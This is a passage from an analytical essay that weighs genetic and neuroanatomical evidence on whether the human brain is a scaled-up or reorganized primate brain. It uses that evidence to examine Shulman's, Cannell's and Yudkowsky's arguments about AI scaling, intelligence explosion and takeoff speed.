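Jan Fischer and colleagues ran the reverse experiment in 2022 using brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. When they disabled ARHGAP11B in human organoids, the number of these precursor cells fell to about the chimpanzee level. Adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids raised the number. Organoids are a limited model because they usually reach only three or four millimetres across and lack working blood vessels (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Emerging brain organoids*, 2025). They are reasonable evidence about how early precursor cells divide, but much weaker evidence about mature circuits.

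The NOTCH2NL genes act on the same stage of development. They strengthen a signal that keeps precursor cells dividing instead of turning into neurons. In 2018 Ian Fiddes, David Haussler and colleagues deleted these genes from human organoids, which then made neurons too early and ended up smaller. Working separately, Ikuo Suzuki, Pierre Vanderhaeghen and colleagues added one of the genes to human precursor cells, which multiplied for longer and eventually produced more neurons.

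SRGAP2C affects neurons after they have formed. It arose as a copy of an older gene between two and three million years ago, and its protein blocks the older gene's protein. In 2012 Cécile Charrier, Franck Polleux and colleagues showed that mouse neurons with SRGAP2C grow more dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where most excitatory synapses form, and that the spines take longer to mature. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues studied mice that carried the gene throughout the cortex. Neurons in the upper layers received more connections from other parts of the cortex, and the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. In 2024 Baptiste Libé-Philippot and colleagues suppressed SRGAP2C and a sister gene in human neurons transplanted into mouse brains. The synapses matured much faster than human synapses normally do.

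No other living species has all three genes in working form, but this alone doesn't show that the human brain was reorganized. Scaling up a primate brain also takes genetic changes, and the ones that arose in the human line would naturally be specific to humans. If ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL only give precursor cells more rounds of division, they are how an ordinary primate brain became a large one, and such genes would fit Finlay and Darlington's idea of a stretched schedule of development. SRGAP2C is different because it alters how many connections a neuron receives and how long those connections take to mature, which could change how a brain learns without changing its number of neurons.

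In mice, SRGAP2C improved learning by changing connections in the brain, without first enlarging it. In 2021, Lei Xing and colleagues found that mice with ARHGAP11B grew a larger cortex and became more flexible in a memory task. Either kind of change can therefore help a mouse on at least some tests, but neither result shows how much each contributed to human thought.

Growth and reorganization are not always easy to separate. ARHGAP11B adds neurons mainly to the upper layers of the cortex, which carry many of the connections between cortical areas, so a gene for growth can also change the proportions of a circuit. Conversely, the slow development of human synapses may partly reflect brain size, since primates with larger brains generally take longer to mature. To show reorganization, researchers would need to compare the pace of synapse development across many primates and find that humans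 are slower than their brain size predicts.

Broad searches for fast-changing genes are less informative. *Network-based analysis reveals genetic diversity of human-brain expressed genes* (Ma, Yuan and Wang, 2026) compared 13,522 genes that are active in the brains of humans and macaques, and identified 450 that had changed unusually fast. For each gene, it divided the rate of DNA changes that alter the protein by the rate of changes that do not. A ratio above 1 is the usual sign that selection favoured change, but the study's cut-off works out at 0.88, so some of the 450 may just be genes that can change without doing much harm. Many of them are involved in immunity or metabolism. Comparing two species also cannot show which lineage changed, so some of these genes may have changed only in macaques.

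### The properties of human neurons

Electrical signals weaken as they travel along a dendrite, which is a problem for large neurons because their dendrites are longer. In 2021 Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and colleagues recorded from the large output neurons in layer 5 of the cortex in ten mammals, from the Etruscan shrew to humans. They measured conductance, or how easily charged particles pass through the channels in a cell's membrane.

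The researchers found that, in nine of the species, those with larger neurons had fewer of them in a given volume of cortex, but each neuron had more conductance, and the two effects cancelled out. A cubic millimetre of cortex therefore had about the same total conductance in a shrew as in a macaque. Human neurons were the exception, with far less conductance than expected for their size. The researchers suggested that this saves energy, because cells use energy to pump charged particles back across their membranes, and that the human brain may use the saved energy for something else, such as more synapses.

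The reorganization account needs evidence like this, which compares humans with a scaling line and finds a clear departure from it. The finding also makes the low cortical neuron count that Azevedo and colleagues reported more interesting, because that count implied unusually large neurons. But the ten species included no nonhuman apes, so the change may have happened before the human line split from the chimpanzee line. The human samples came from neurosurgery patients, whose tissue may not be typical, and nobody has shown that lower conductance makes a brain better at reasoning.

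In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad, Trygve Bakken and colleagues compared gene activity in single cells from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. The cells came from the middle temporal gyrus, which the arcuate fasciculus reaches strongly in humans. All five species had nearly the same types of cell, in similar proportions. This supports the scaled-up account, since a new human ability does not seem to have required a new kind of neuron, at least in this region.

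The activity of genes within those cells had changed more. Chimpanzee neurons resembled gorilla neurons more than human ones, even though chimpanzees are more closely related to humans, so gene activity must have changed faster in the human line than in the chimpanzee line. Several hundred genes had a distinctively human pattern of activity, and many of them affect synapses and the signals between cells. The changes were even larger in glial cells. Human cortex seems to have the usual primate cell types but different gene activity, particularly in genes that affect synapses. But gene activity is only indirect evidence of what a circuit computes, and a larger brain may need some of these changes just to keep working.

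### How the scaled-up account replies

Supporters of the scaled-up account can argue that seven million years, or about 280,000 generations of 25 years, is a short time for evolution to build and perfect elaborate new mental machinery. But ARHGAP11B gained its new effect from a single changed DNA letter, and SRGAP2C can alter synapses across the whole cortex at once. The shortage of time is therefore a good argument against many separate new faculties, each with its own complex circuitry, but not against a few small changes with wide effects, such as the single mutation that Dehaene and colleagues suggest.

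A more serious problem for this case is that researchers have rarely linked a difference in tissue to a difference in thought. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists many differences in tissue. For example, Broca's area, a frontal region involved in speech, has more space between cell bodies for dendrites and synapses in humans than in apes. In part of the temporal lobe, the columns of neurons are spaced more widely on the left side than on the right in humans but not in chimpanzees. These are plausible places to look for the basis of language. Yet *Evolutionary signatures in deep white matter architecture* states that even the large difference in the arcuate is not enough to explain why chimpanzees do not speak. Nobody knows what the weak arcuate connection does in chimpanzees.

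Matching areas to abilities can also mislead because a distinctively human area may have a function that is not distinctively human. One area at the front and side of the human prefrontal cortex has connections unlike those of any single macaque area. People use it to judge in advance whether they are likely to succeed at a task. *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, a 2026 study, found that macaques also make such judgements, using two nearby prefrontal areas.

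Every other primate has peculiarities too, but researchers look for them less eagerly. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans*, a 2025 study, describes a bundle like the arcuate in marmosets, small monkeys that call to one another often, and treats it as having evolved separately from ours. Raia and Melchionna (2026), in *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage*, describe another example from work on 51 primate species. A part of the cerebellum that exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex roughly doubled in relative size in capuchins, spider monkeys and their relatives, and independently in Old World monkeys. It grew again in apes and again in humans. Its relative size accounts for about half of the variation in general intelligence between species.

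Raia and Melchionna rightly present this as evidence against uniform scaling. But it also makes reorganization look like a normal part of primate evolution, so the human brain may not be unusual in having been reorganized. It is therefore more useful to compare how much the human line changed with how much other lines changed over the same time. Two studies have done this, and both favour the reorganization account. Jorstad's group found that neurons changed faster on the human line than on the chimpanzee line. Raia and Melchionna studied 161 casts of the inside of the skull, from 81 species of living and extinct monkeys, apes and hominins, and report that differences in shape between the left and right sides evolved exceptionally fast in hominins. Neither study shows how the changes affected thought, and a lineage whose brain tripled in size might be expected to change quickly in other ways.

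## The argument that an enlarged brain means easy gains

Forecasters who start from the scaled-up account reason that if evolution needed no new idea to get from an ape's mind to a human one, AI developers may be able to keep raising intelligence just by making systems larger and training them for longer. The most developed version of this argument comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He outlined it in 2021, when Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed AI forecasting online. A fuller version appears in the podcast interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* in 2023. It has four premises:

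1. Humans evolved a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, on the same plan, and a longer childhood in which to train it.
2. The extra brain and the extra learning produced the new human abilities.
3. Other animals stopped short because a larger brain would have cost them more offspring than it gained them, even if it had made them more intelligent.
4. AI developers do not face the costs that stopped those animals.

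Patel drew the strongest conclusion, that AI systems "should just continue to become very smart". Shulman agreed, and added that AI is being developed in an economy where jobs such as software engineering reward thinking far more than muscle or resistance to disease. But he had brought up evolution to support the narrower claim that enlarging existing systems could take them to roughly human ability. Arguing that they could go well beyond that requires a further premise, that the returns continue past the point where evolution stopped.

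Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, is more confident about the anatomy. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) calls the human brain "just a scaled up primate brain". He thinks of a brain as a general learning machine whose intelligence depends on how much computation goes into training it. He estimates that evolution increased this computation about tenfold. Tripling both the brain's size and its learning time gives a ninefold increase, and small adjustments to the brain's settings supply the rest. He argues that this increase was enough for language to emerge.

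Shulman bases the first premise on Herculano-Houzel's cell counts, while Cannell also appeals to genetics. In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, an undated collection of his remarks on the forum LessWrong, he writes that evolution did little more than turn up a few "compute scale dials", and recalls that this involved only about 12 distinct gene changes.

Even if that number is right, a few mutations can change more than brain size and learning time. The gene SRGAP2C, for example, slows the maturation of synapses and increases the number of connections. Cannell could treat the slower maturation as a longer period of learning and the extra connections as one of his small adjustments, but his view would then be hard to distinguish from the milder versions of the reorganization account.

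### Why a larger brain began to pay

The third premise depends on the difference between being more intelligent and leaving more offspring. Suppose a slightly larger brain requires more food and slows growth, which reduces an animal's number of offspring by 3 per cent, while the added intelligence raises it by only 2 per cent. Selection will then keep the brain small, even though the larger one works better. Shulman thinks most animals are in this position, and that human ancestors escaped it because language, teaching and technology increased the reproductive benefit of intelligence.

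A human child grows up among people who know a great deal and are willing to teach, so it gains more useful skills from the same brain and the same year of learning than it otherwise would. Hunting and cooking helped supply the energy for a larger brain. People with larger brains could then learn and pass on more, which made a larger brain still more useful. Selection also favoured other traits that aid learning, including play that continues into adulthood and a strong urge to copy others.

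When Patel asked why other social animals had not evolved in the same way, Shulman replied that natural selection does not favor a larger brain now because it would make technology possible a million years later. Social animals do have larger brains on average, but for most of them further brain growth stops being a net benefit well before language evolves. Capuchin monkeys smash clams open with rocks, and others in the group may copy them, but they do not actively teach the skill, and the group can easily lose it. At some point, human ancestors began to gain skills faster than they lost them.

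A long childhood is also risky. Shulman's example is a small mammal or lizard with a 50 per cent chance of dying every few months. If the period is three months, half of the animals survive a three-month childhood, but only one in 1,024 survives a childhood of 30 months, which is ten periods long. Each survivor of the longer childhood would have to leave 512 times as many offspring as a survivor of the shorter one to break even.

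Shulman's own figure is 2^-10, a 1,024-fold loss. This is the correct share of newborns that survive to 30 months, but using it to compare the two childhoods assumes that no animal dies in the first three months. The correction doesn't affect his point that losses grow exponentially with the length of childhood when the risk of death is constant.

Training an AI system for longer is much easier by comparison. Ten times as much training takes roughly ten times as much computing power, and the system doesn't face a young animal's risk of being killed by a predator before it finishes learning. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), Shulman added that every human has to learn from the beginning, whereas developers can train a system once, on many thousands of chips at the same time, and then copy it.

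The mortality example works much better for mice than for elephants. An animal with a 2 per cent risk of dying each year could add ten years to its childhood and lose only about 18 per cent of its young. Shulman therefore has to rely on the small benefit of intelligence to explain why large, long-lived animals did not evolve more of it.

He tried to estimate that benefit in the discussion with Yudkowsky. IQ is said to predict success much better in science or medicine than in simple manual work, and he guessed that intelligence might matter even less to elephants and orcas, which have no hands. They could benefit four to ten times less than we do. But he also noted that an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person. Energy use rises roughly as body mass to the power of 0.67 or 0.75, so an elephant uses about 12 to 16 times as much energy as a person. A brain that uses as much energy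 as ours would therefore take a correspondingly smaller share of the elephant's total. On these rough numbers, the smaller share of energy makes up for the smaller benefit, so the third premise does not explain the elephant's case.

Shulman also points out that elephants lack the dense packing of neurons found in primates and birds, so an elephant's cortex has about twice the mass of a human's but only a third of the neurons. This is a good reason to think elephants had a harder route to human-level intelligence. But it also means that brain growth increased intelligence in a lineage whose brain design was already unusually well suited to growth, which is a weaker lesson than "bigger is better". An AI developer would need to know whether today's designs scale more like primate brains or elephant brains.

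Patel also asked why humans had not become even more intelligent. Shulman answered that even in recent history the advantages and disadvantages of more intelligence seem to have been closely balanced, since energy used by the brain was not available for surviving famine or fighting disease. Selection also removes harmful mutations fastest when they affect the traits that matter most for survival. If malaria killed more people than slightly lower intelligence did, mutations that weakened resistance to malaria would disappear sooner than those that weakened the brain. This suggests that most people's brains have many small defects and typical human ability is below what the human design allows.

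### Whether the next enlargement would pay as well

Shulman's explanation of why human brains grew makes it harder to infer how much intelligence the growth added. If language and technology had raised the reproductive benefit of intelligence enough, selection could have enlarged the brain whether each addition made people much more intelligent or only slightly more. The speed of the growth is therefore much better evidence of that reproductive benefit than of the marginal gain in intelligence.

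An anatomist would find the same enlarged primate brain whether the gains from added size were growing or shrinking, so the shared plan does not settle which is true either. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, quoted in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, thinks diminishing returns from adding brain cells are very likely, partly because communication already takes 80 per cent of the energy used by the human cortex. Chips have different wiring constraints, so his view is better evidence about brains than about AI. But Shulman himself estimates, from differences among living people, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about two standard deviations of cognitive ability, which is a large gain but much smaller than the one from ape to human.

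Cannell accepts that scaling works but doubts that takeoff could happen in days or hours. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he supposes that each further level of capability takes about ten times as much computation as the last. He estimates that training a human-level system would take 10^24 to 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that all the world's high-end AI chips, then fewer than a million, could together do about 10^26 a day.

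At the top of that range, the first level above human would take 10^27 operations, or ten days using all of those chips. At the bottom, the first two levels would together take just over a day, and the third would take another ten days. These times depend heavily on his assumptions. He noted that successive GPT models seemed to differ by a factor of 100 in computation, and with that factor the first level at the top of the range would take 100 days. With ten times as many chips, each of these times would be a tenth as long.

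Cannell's calculation also shows that the contrast between exponential and near-linear costs leaves out how much training each gain in ability requires. Ten times as much training may cost only ten times as much, but if each equal step in ability needs ten times as much training as the step before, the cost of ability still rises exponentially. Developers are better off than mice in Shulman's example, but their next step in ability may still be expensive.

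Developers face constraints too. Patel put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at 50 to 100 million dollars, and pointed out that four more tenfold increases would bring it to as much as a trillion. Shulman thought the value of automating human work could justify very large sums, but he also said that moving so much of the world's money, chips and researchers into AI can happen only once. If it were not enough, progress would have to wait for ordinary economic growth. The fourth premise is therefore too strong, because developers have escaped the constraints on animals but still face economic ones.

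Shulman nevertheless told Yudkowsky that he expected an intelligence explosion within a year of broadly human-level AI, mainly because AI systems would do AI research. He told Patel that the labour and investment needed to keep improving chips rose only 18-fold while computing power per dollar rose a millionfold. That is about four doublings of labour and investment for about 20 doublings of computing power, or nearly five for each one. If AI systems could replace the researchers, each doubling of computing power would supply more research labour than the next doubling needed, and progress would speed up. This argument could be right even if human evolution had depended on many new circuits, so rejecting the scaled-up account does not refute it.

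### Brain size as model size, childhood as training

In the argument, brain size also corresponds to the number of parameters in an AI model (the numbers adjusted during training), and childhood corresponds to training data. Shulman adds that an animal's motivations correspond to a model's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training. A child who enjoys copying adults and thinking about abstract problems is, in effect, training on different things from a young chimpanzee.

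Patel and Shulman applied this analogy to Chinchilla scaling, a result from the AI company DeepMind about how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. Shulman said that by this standard a brain of human size should have many millions of years of education. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, the brain would need about 2,000 trillion tokens. Cannell estimates that humans think at about ten tokens a second, so the training would take more than six million years.

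On this view, animals are badly undertrained because they die long before they have learned all that their brains could hold. AI developers can then make large gains through more training, an option that was closed to evolution. However, this result depends almost entirely on how one counts a child's experience. Children take in sights, sounds and touch as well as words. If that came to ten million units of data a second instead of ten, a child would reach the same target in about six years. There is no agreed way to choose between these rates. In addition, the 20-to-1 rule comes from artificial networks. Shulman accepts that brains learn more efficiently than those networks did in 2023, so a brain might need far less data.

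Size and training may not be interchangeable either. Cannell says a brain-sized network trained for one human lifetime would take about as much computation as a network a hundredth the size trained for far longer, but he doesn't expect the two to have the same abilities. In 2023 he judged that GPT-4, which he thought might have trained on a thousand human lifetimes of data, knew far more than any person but lacked much of an expert's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If he was right, combining brain size and childhood into one tenfold increase hides which human abilities came from each.

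Cannell still maintains in his forum comments that the same scaling laws apply to brains and artificial networks. When another user asked how he knew, he cited his study of both fields and some of his own essays. To establish a scaling law for brains, researchers would have to measure ability while brain size and experience varied separately. Human evolution increased both together, and changed motivation and culture as well.

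Shulman is more cautious. He told Yudkowsky that he leaned towards the analogy but that it was "not cleanly and conclusively shown", and that the evolutionary explanations he had looked into were "not fully satisfying". He was concerned that brain volume accounts for only a minority of the genetic influences on cognitive ability among people. The rest might come from harmful mutations or from differences in attention, motivation and length of childhood, all of which would fit his account. But to find out, researchers would need much more detailed data on what these genes do and how they changed over time. Some of the genes might improve the brain's wiring or the way it learns. If such changes also accounted for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, the second premise would be false.

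### The argument since 2023

Neither Shulman nor Cannell seems to have published a revised version of the argument in 2025 or 2026. Shulman's most recent substantial restatement appears to be the 2024 interview, in which Wiblin asked whether greater intelligence might bring sharply declining returns. Shulman replied that his case for explosive economic growth hardly depends on the answer, because it requires very large numbers of AI systems that match the best humans and work all the time.

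He did expect some gains beyond that level. Wages roughly double and then quadruple as people go from high school to university and graduate degrees, and he thought a million years of education might bring 4, 8 or 16 times the wages of a typical graduate-degree holder. A million years is 50,000 times the roughly 20 years of education that a doctorate takes, so nearly 16 doublings of education would bring two to four doublings of wages. Wages are a crude measure of intelligence, but he was forecasting steeply diminishing returns to training. He expected most growth to come instead from copying capable systems and putting them to work, which would be possible even if intelligence were hard to raise above the human level.

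## The argument that evolution kept finding better algorithms

Yudkowsky also expects AI to move easily past the human level, but he denies that enlarging an ape's brain would have been enough to make a human. In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argues that evolution kept improving the brain's algorithms, and that brains grew because these improvements made extra tissue more useful.

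Yudkowsky argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold were enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, since strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. (The increase to the living human average was closer to threefold, but this makes little difference.) He concludes that most of the difference between the two is algorithmic. This follows only if selection for larger brains was strong throughout. If larger brains left most animals with fewer offspring, as Shulman thinks, brains would have stayed small even if they could easily have grown. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked Yudkowsky to calculate how fast humans should have evolved if size was what mattered, but he had no calculation to offer.

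### Why a more efficient brain might grow

The rest of the argument uses reasoning from economics. An animal can use a unit of energy for its brain, its immune system or any other part of its body. If a little more energy would add more offspring when used by the immune system than by the brain, selection will favour animals that shift energy from the brain to the immune system. Each further shift will bring a smaller gain, until the last unit of energy adds the same number of offspring in either use.

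The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. The result could be a smaller brain that uses less energy, or a brain that still uses 20 per cent and does more thinking.

He gives two reasons why the brain might shrink. An animal that already outwits every deer it hunts gains little from being smarter still, just as someone whose rooms are bright enough will use efficient light bulbs to save money rather than to get more light. Alternatively, one part of the brain may hold back the rest. He compares this to making meals of one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. If buns took no work, nine hot dogs would still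 take 45 units and the tenth another ten, so 54 units would still make only nine meals.

However, hominin brains grew and used more energy. Economists call this kind of outcome the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms raised the return on brain tissue, and that neither the mental benefit of extra tissue nor the reproductive benefit of extra thought was falling sharply.

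Brain growth is good evidence against very sharply diminishing returns, but it is compatible with returns that diminish quite a lot, as a simple model shows. Let B be brain size, a the efficiency of the brain's algorithms, v the value of intelligence for reproduction, and c the reproductive burden of each unit of brain. Suppose the benefit is v·√(a·B) and the total burden is c·B. The benefit minus the burden is then greatest when B = v²a/(4c²). Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore doubles the best brain size, even though doubling the brain with the same algorithms raises the benefit by only 41 per cent. If the benefit grew with the logarithm of a·B instead, better algorithms would leave the best brain size unchanged, and if it levelled off faster than that, they would make the best brain size smaller.

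### What brain growth does not reveal

Yudkowsky says we can learn very little from the fourfold increase in hominin brain size about how much a larger brain would add if its algorithms stayed the same. He argues that this growth is evidence about rising returns in reproduction, and should not be read directly as a rate at which size turns into intelligence. When he announced the paper, he gave this point as an example of an idea that would be new to readers.

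The benefit of a larger brain depends on how much ability the extra size adds (the cognitive return on size) and how many offspring the extra ability adds (the fitness return on cognition). Suppose a brain 10 per cent larger makes an animal 8 per cent more able, and each 1 per cent of ability adds 0.1 per cent more offspring. The larger brain then adds 0.8 per cent more offspring. It would add just as many if it made the animal only 1 per cent more able and each 1 per cent of ability added 0.8 per cent more offspring. Brains would grow equally fast in both cases, but an AI developer would gain eight times as much ability from size in the first case. Even very high ability may not lead to many offspring. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many considered the cleverest person of his time and who had one child.

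Some people argue that each equal step in intelligence needs several times as much computing power as the last. Yudkowsky answers that the human line did not need a brain a hundred times larger, even after millions of years of better algorithms. That refutes only a strong version of the claim, because better algorithms can mask a steep hardware requirement. If each step took ten times the hardware with the algorithms fixed, a fourfold increase in hardware would supply 0.6 of a step, and better algorithms could have supplied the rest.

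Hardware and algorithms may also make each other more valuable. A 1 per cent improvement that costs a million dollars is a bad purchase for a company worth ten million but a good one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, a better algorithm brings more benefit in a larger brain. Yudkowsky thinks such a loop may have kept hominin brains growing. An AI design that could improve itself significantly, but not enough to sustain the process, might likewise keep improving itself if given far more computing power, though he sees no way to estimate how likely this is.

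The same reasoning applies when brains shrink. Living people have smaller brains than Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*, and Yudkowsky allows that algorithms may have kept improving while the brain's total demands on the body fell. If so, either the reproductive benefit of thinking or the cognitive benefit of more tissue must have levelled off. Only the second would matter to an AI developer, and we cannot tell from the fossil record whether it happened. This is a problem for forecasters, who care more about returns at the human level and beyond than about returns two million years ago.

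### A new way of life instead of a new algorithm

Larger brains became more worthwhile, but not necessarily because of a better algorithm. In the model above, the optimal brain size quadruples if the value of intelligence doubles or the burden of brain tissue halves, with no change in how the brain works. Shulman's account relies on both changes, with language, teaching and technology making intelligence more valuable, and hunting and cooking reducing the burden of brain tissue.

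Yudkowsky replied in the 2021 discussions that greater cognitive ability created the part of the human niche that rewards thinking, so that part cannot explain how the process began. He is right that a niche full of tools and teachers needs a starting point. Free hands alone do not seem to have been enough, since *Australopithecus* walked upright for over a million years with little brain growth. But a small start would be enough if learned skills then built up and made the next increase in brain size more valuable. That start could have been a better algorithm, a richer diet or more useful habits, and the final brain size would be the same in each case.

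### Whether each gain took more selection

Yudkowsky's second argument concerns how much total selection for intelligence each gain required. By his dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took 1.8 million years to become *Homo sapiens*. If each stage had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second stage would have taken 32 million years.

He anticipates the objection that these are names for fossils and may not mark equal steps in intelligence. He replies that tools, campfires, throats shaped for speech and brain size all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate. This is an impression, and even for brain size it depends on whether growth is measured in millilitres or as a percentage. The average rose by about 510 ml between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* and by about 540 ml between *Homo erectus* and Pleistocene *Homo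 sapiens*. These increases are nearly equal in millilitres, but the first more than doubled the brain and the second enlarged it by 56 per cent, and nobody knows which measure is closer to intelligence.

Yudkowsky also argues that steeply diminishing returns would have let other species catch up. If complex grammar was much harder to evolve than a simple protolanguage, chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage while hominins were still evolving grammar. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of the others. But hominins did have close rivals. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of *Homo sapiens* at the time, and the gap between humans and other living animals is partly due to the Neanderthals' extinction, as Suddendorf argued. Chimpanzees may have stayed behind because language would have been less useful to them.

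A stronger objection is that selection for intelligence increased over time. If it became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, improvements could have become enormously harder to find over those 1.8 million years without arriving more slowly. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably did shift towards the brain, because people compete through intelligence far more than scorpions do. His earlier blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* held instead that natural selection had not sped up in hominins and had come upon a run of easy improvements, each leading to the next. If selection may have strengthened, an acceleration in brain growth is no longer evidence that improvements were getting easier.

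Yudkowsky says that human brains "look a lot like scaled-up chimpanzee brains", with a larger prefrontal cortex and various small adjustments, although stronger selection might be expected to produce a largely new organ. His explanation is that complex machinery has to evolve in sequence. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection cannot favour B until A is common, and a mutation that depends on both must wait for both. Stronger selection speeds up each step, but the steps must still happen in order. He therefore accepts much of the scaled-up account's anatomy and disagrees mainly about the circuits.

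His main answer to the objection comes from population genetics. A new mutation that increases an animal's expected offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. For an advantage of 0.003 per cent, the time is 875,000 generations, about three times as many as have passed since the human line split from the chimpanzee line. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen very low, human evolution would have almost stopped.

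This sets a minimum for the reproductive benefit of each mutation, but not for the intelligence it adds. If intelligence became ten times as valuable for reproduction, a mutation that added a tenth as much of it would spread just as fast. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen through sexual selection, where an animal that seems only slightly cleverer may win far more mates, and says that his estimate should come down to the extent that it did. He otherwise considers this reading of the evidence "baroque". It doesn't seem so, because his own claim that competition increasingly depended on brains implies that each unit of intelligence became more valuable, as does Shulman's account of language and teaching. The genetic evidence rules out a collapse in returns, but not a gradual decline in the intelligence gained from each mutation.

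### Looking back from a planet where it worked

Even if intelligence was extremely unlikely to evolve, we would still find that it had evolved on Earth, because observers exist only on planets where it did. Yudkowsky discusses this problem of observer selection using work by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and an earlier result by Hanson.

Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks in order. Each lock takes at least ten hours on average, and some take a hundred, so nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed spend no longer, on average, on the hundred-hour locks than on the ten-hour ones, because anyone who took as long as a hard lock typically takes ran out of time. The winners therefore can't tell from their own times how hard each lock was, but they should expect to have opened the hard locks at fairly even intervals over the five hours.

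This reasoning makes a hidden obstacle unlikely in the step to human intelligence. If evolution had to pass five very improbable steps in four billion years, the last being human intelligence, each would take 800 million years on average. The chance that a particular step took five million years or less would be about 0.5 per cent. For 50 million years, roughly the time Yudkowsky allows between mouse-like ancestors and humans, it would be about 5 per cent. He concludes that the hard steps, if there were any, probably came much earlier, perhaps at the origin of life or of multicellular animals.

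This is a good answer to the worry about one wildly improbable event, but it doesn't address a milder bias. Even on Earth, forecasters study the lineage that reached human intelligence first, and that lineage probably had an unusually easy path. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, suggested in the 2021 discussions that elephants might have become highly intelligent within another 100 million years or so if primates had not done so first.

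Yudkowsky applies the evolutionary argument to AI by assuming that engineers can do anything natural selection can do by trial and error, and with less effort, because they can plan ahead. For example, evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, but engineers can design a whole one. He would therefore be astonished if building an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* took 80 years and getting from there to *Homo sapiens* took another 90, since evolution spent so much longer on the first part. He compares human intelligence to icing on a chimpanzee cake, which supports the idea that AI would move quickly from near-human to human ability. For progress beyond that, he argues only that there is no known reason for it to become much harder just above the human level, and that people are so bad at tasks such as mental arithmetic that much better designs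 must be possible.

### A general ability

In 2013 Yudkowsky described the human advantage as a matter of degree, "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than a chimpanzee's. In 2021 he drew a sharper line, saying that chimpanzees are not general. He argued that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals gave humans an ability that also worked for nuclear engineering, whereas no chimpanzee builds a spaceship that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon. Because natural selection could have added only a limited number of genes in the time available, he inferred that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can open up many fields at once, and that AI developers might come upon a similar change. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares built on the same contrast in *A central AI alignment problem*, which predicts a "sharp left turn" when AI systems begin to work well in domains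 far from their training.

Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks about chimpanzees responded to an earlier essay by Christiano, who had argued that chimpanzees are poor at human work because evolution never selected them for it. Christiano argued that AI developers do select for usefulness, so they would find and sell weaker forms of a general ability long before the full version. Yudkowsky answered that humans still prove a jump in general ability is possible, whatever route AI takes. That is true, but the two disagree about how likely developers are to encounter such a jump without warning, and its being possible doesn't settle that.

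Cotra then asked Yudkowsky whether he really thought there had been a major algorithmic innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky said his model did not require one in the way it required some improvement between dinosaurs and hominins. He was much surer of that earlier improvement, because a large dinosaur could have run a big brain on a small share of its energy and none did. He expected about 95 per cent of what made human brains worth enlarging to have been present already in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, with many smaller genetic changes to brain circuits since then.

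This concession brings him close to the scaled-up account, in which the human brain is an enlarged version of an already good primate design. It also raises a problem that Cotra pointed out. If the important innovation came long before humans, its counterpart in AI might be neural networks or the methods for training them, which already exist. We would then have less reason to expect another great leap from a new idea, and more reason to expect steady gains from scale.

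The anatomy matters to Yudkowsky because, as he told Cotra, intelligence would be less dangerous by default if human evolution had just added more of the same tissue for predictable returns. Both accounts may promise easy gains, but on the scaled-up account developers could see them coming. He said that dated changes in brain-related genes would help his case. SRGAP2C, which arose two to three million years ago and alters connections between neurons, is a good example. He also offered as evidence that the prefrontal cortex had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain, but this is much shakier. Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* reports a study that found the growth of the frontal cortex since the chimpanzee split "unremarkable".

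By 2025 Yudkowsky had moved further from the claim that most of the difference was algorithmic. That year he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A page of its online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, describes the human brain as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware" that chimpanzees have. It mentions some wiring differences and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but treats size as the main anatomical difference. Another page, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, says a smooth path leads from chimpanzee-like brains to ours, with no added module for being very smart, and that nobody could have told from the brains alone which species would walk on the Moon.

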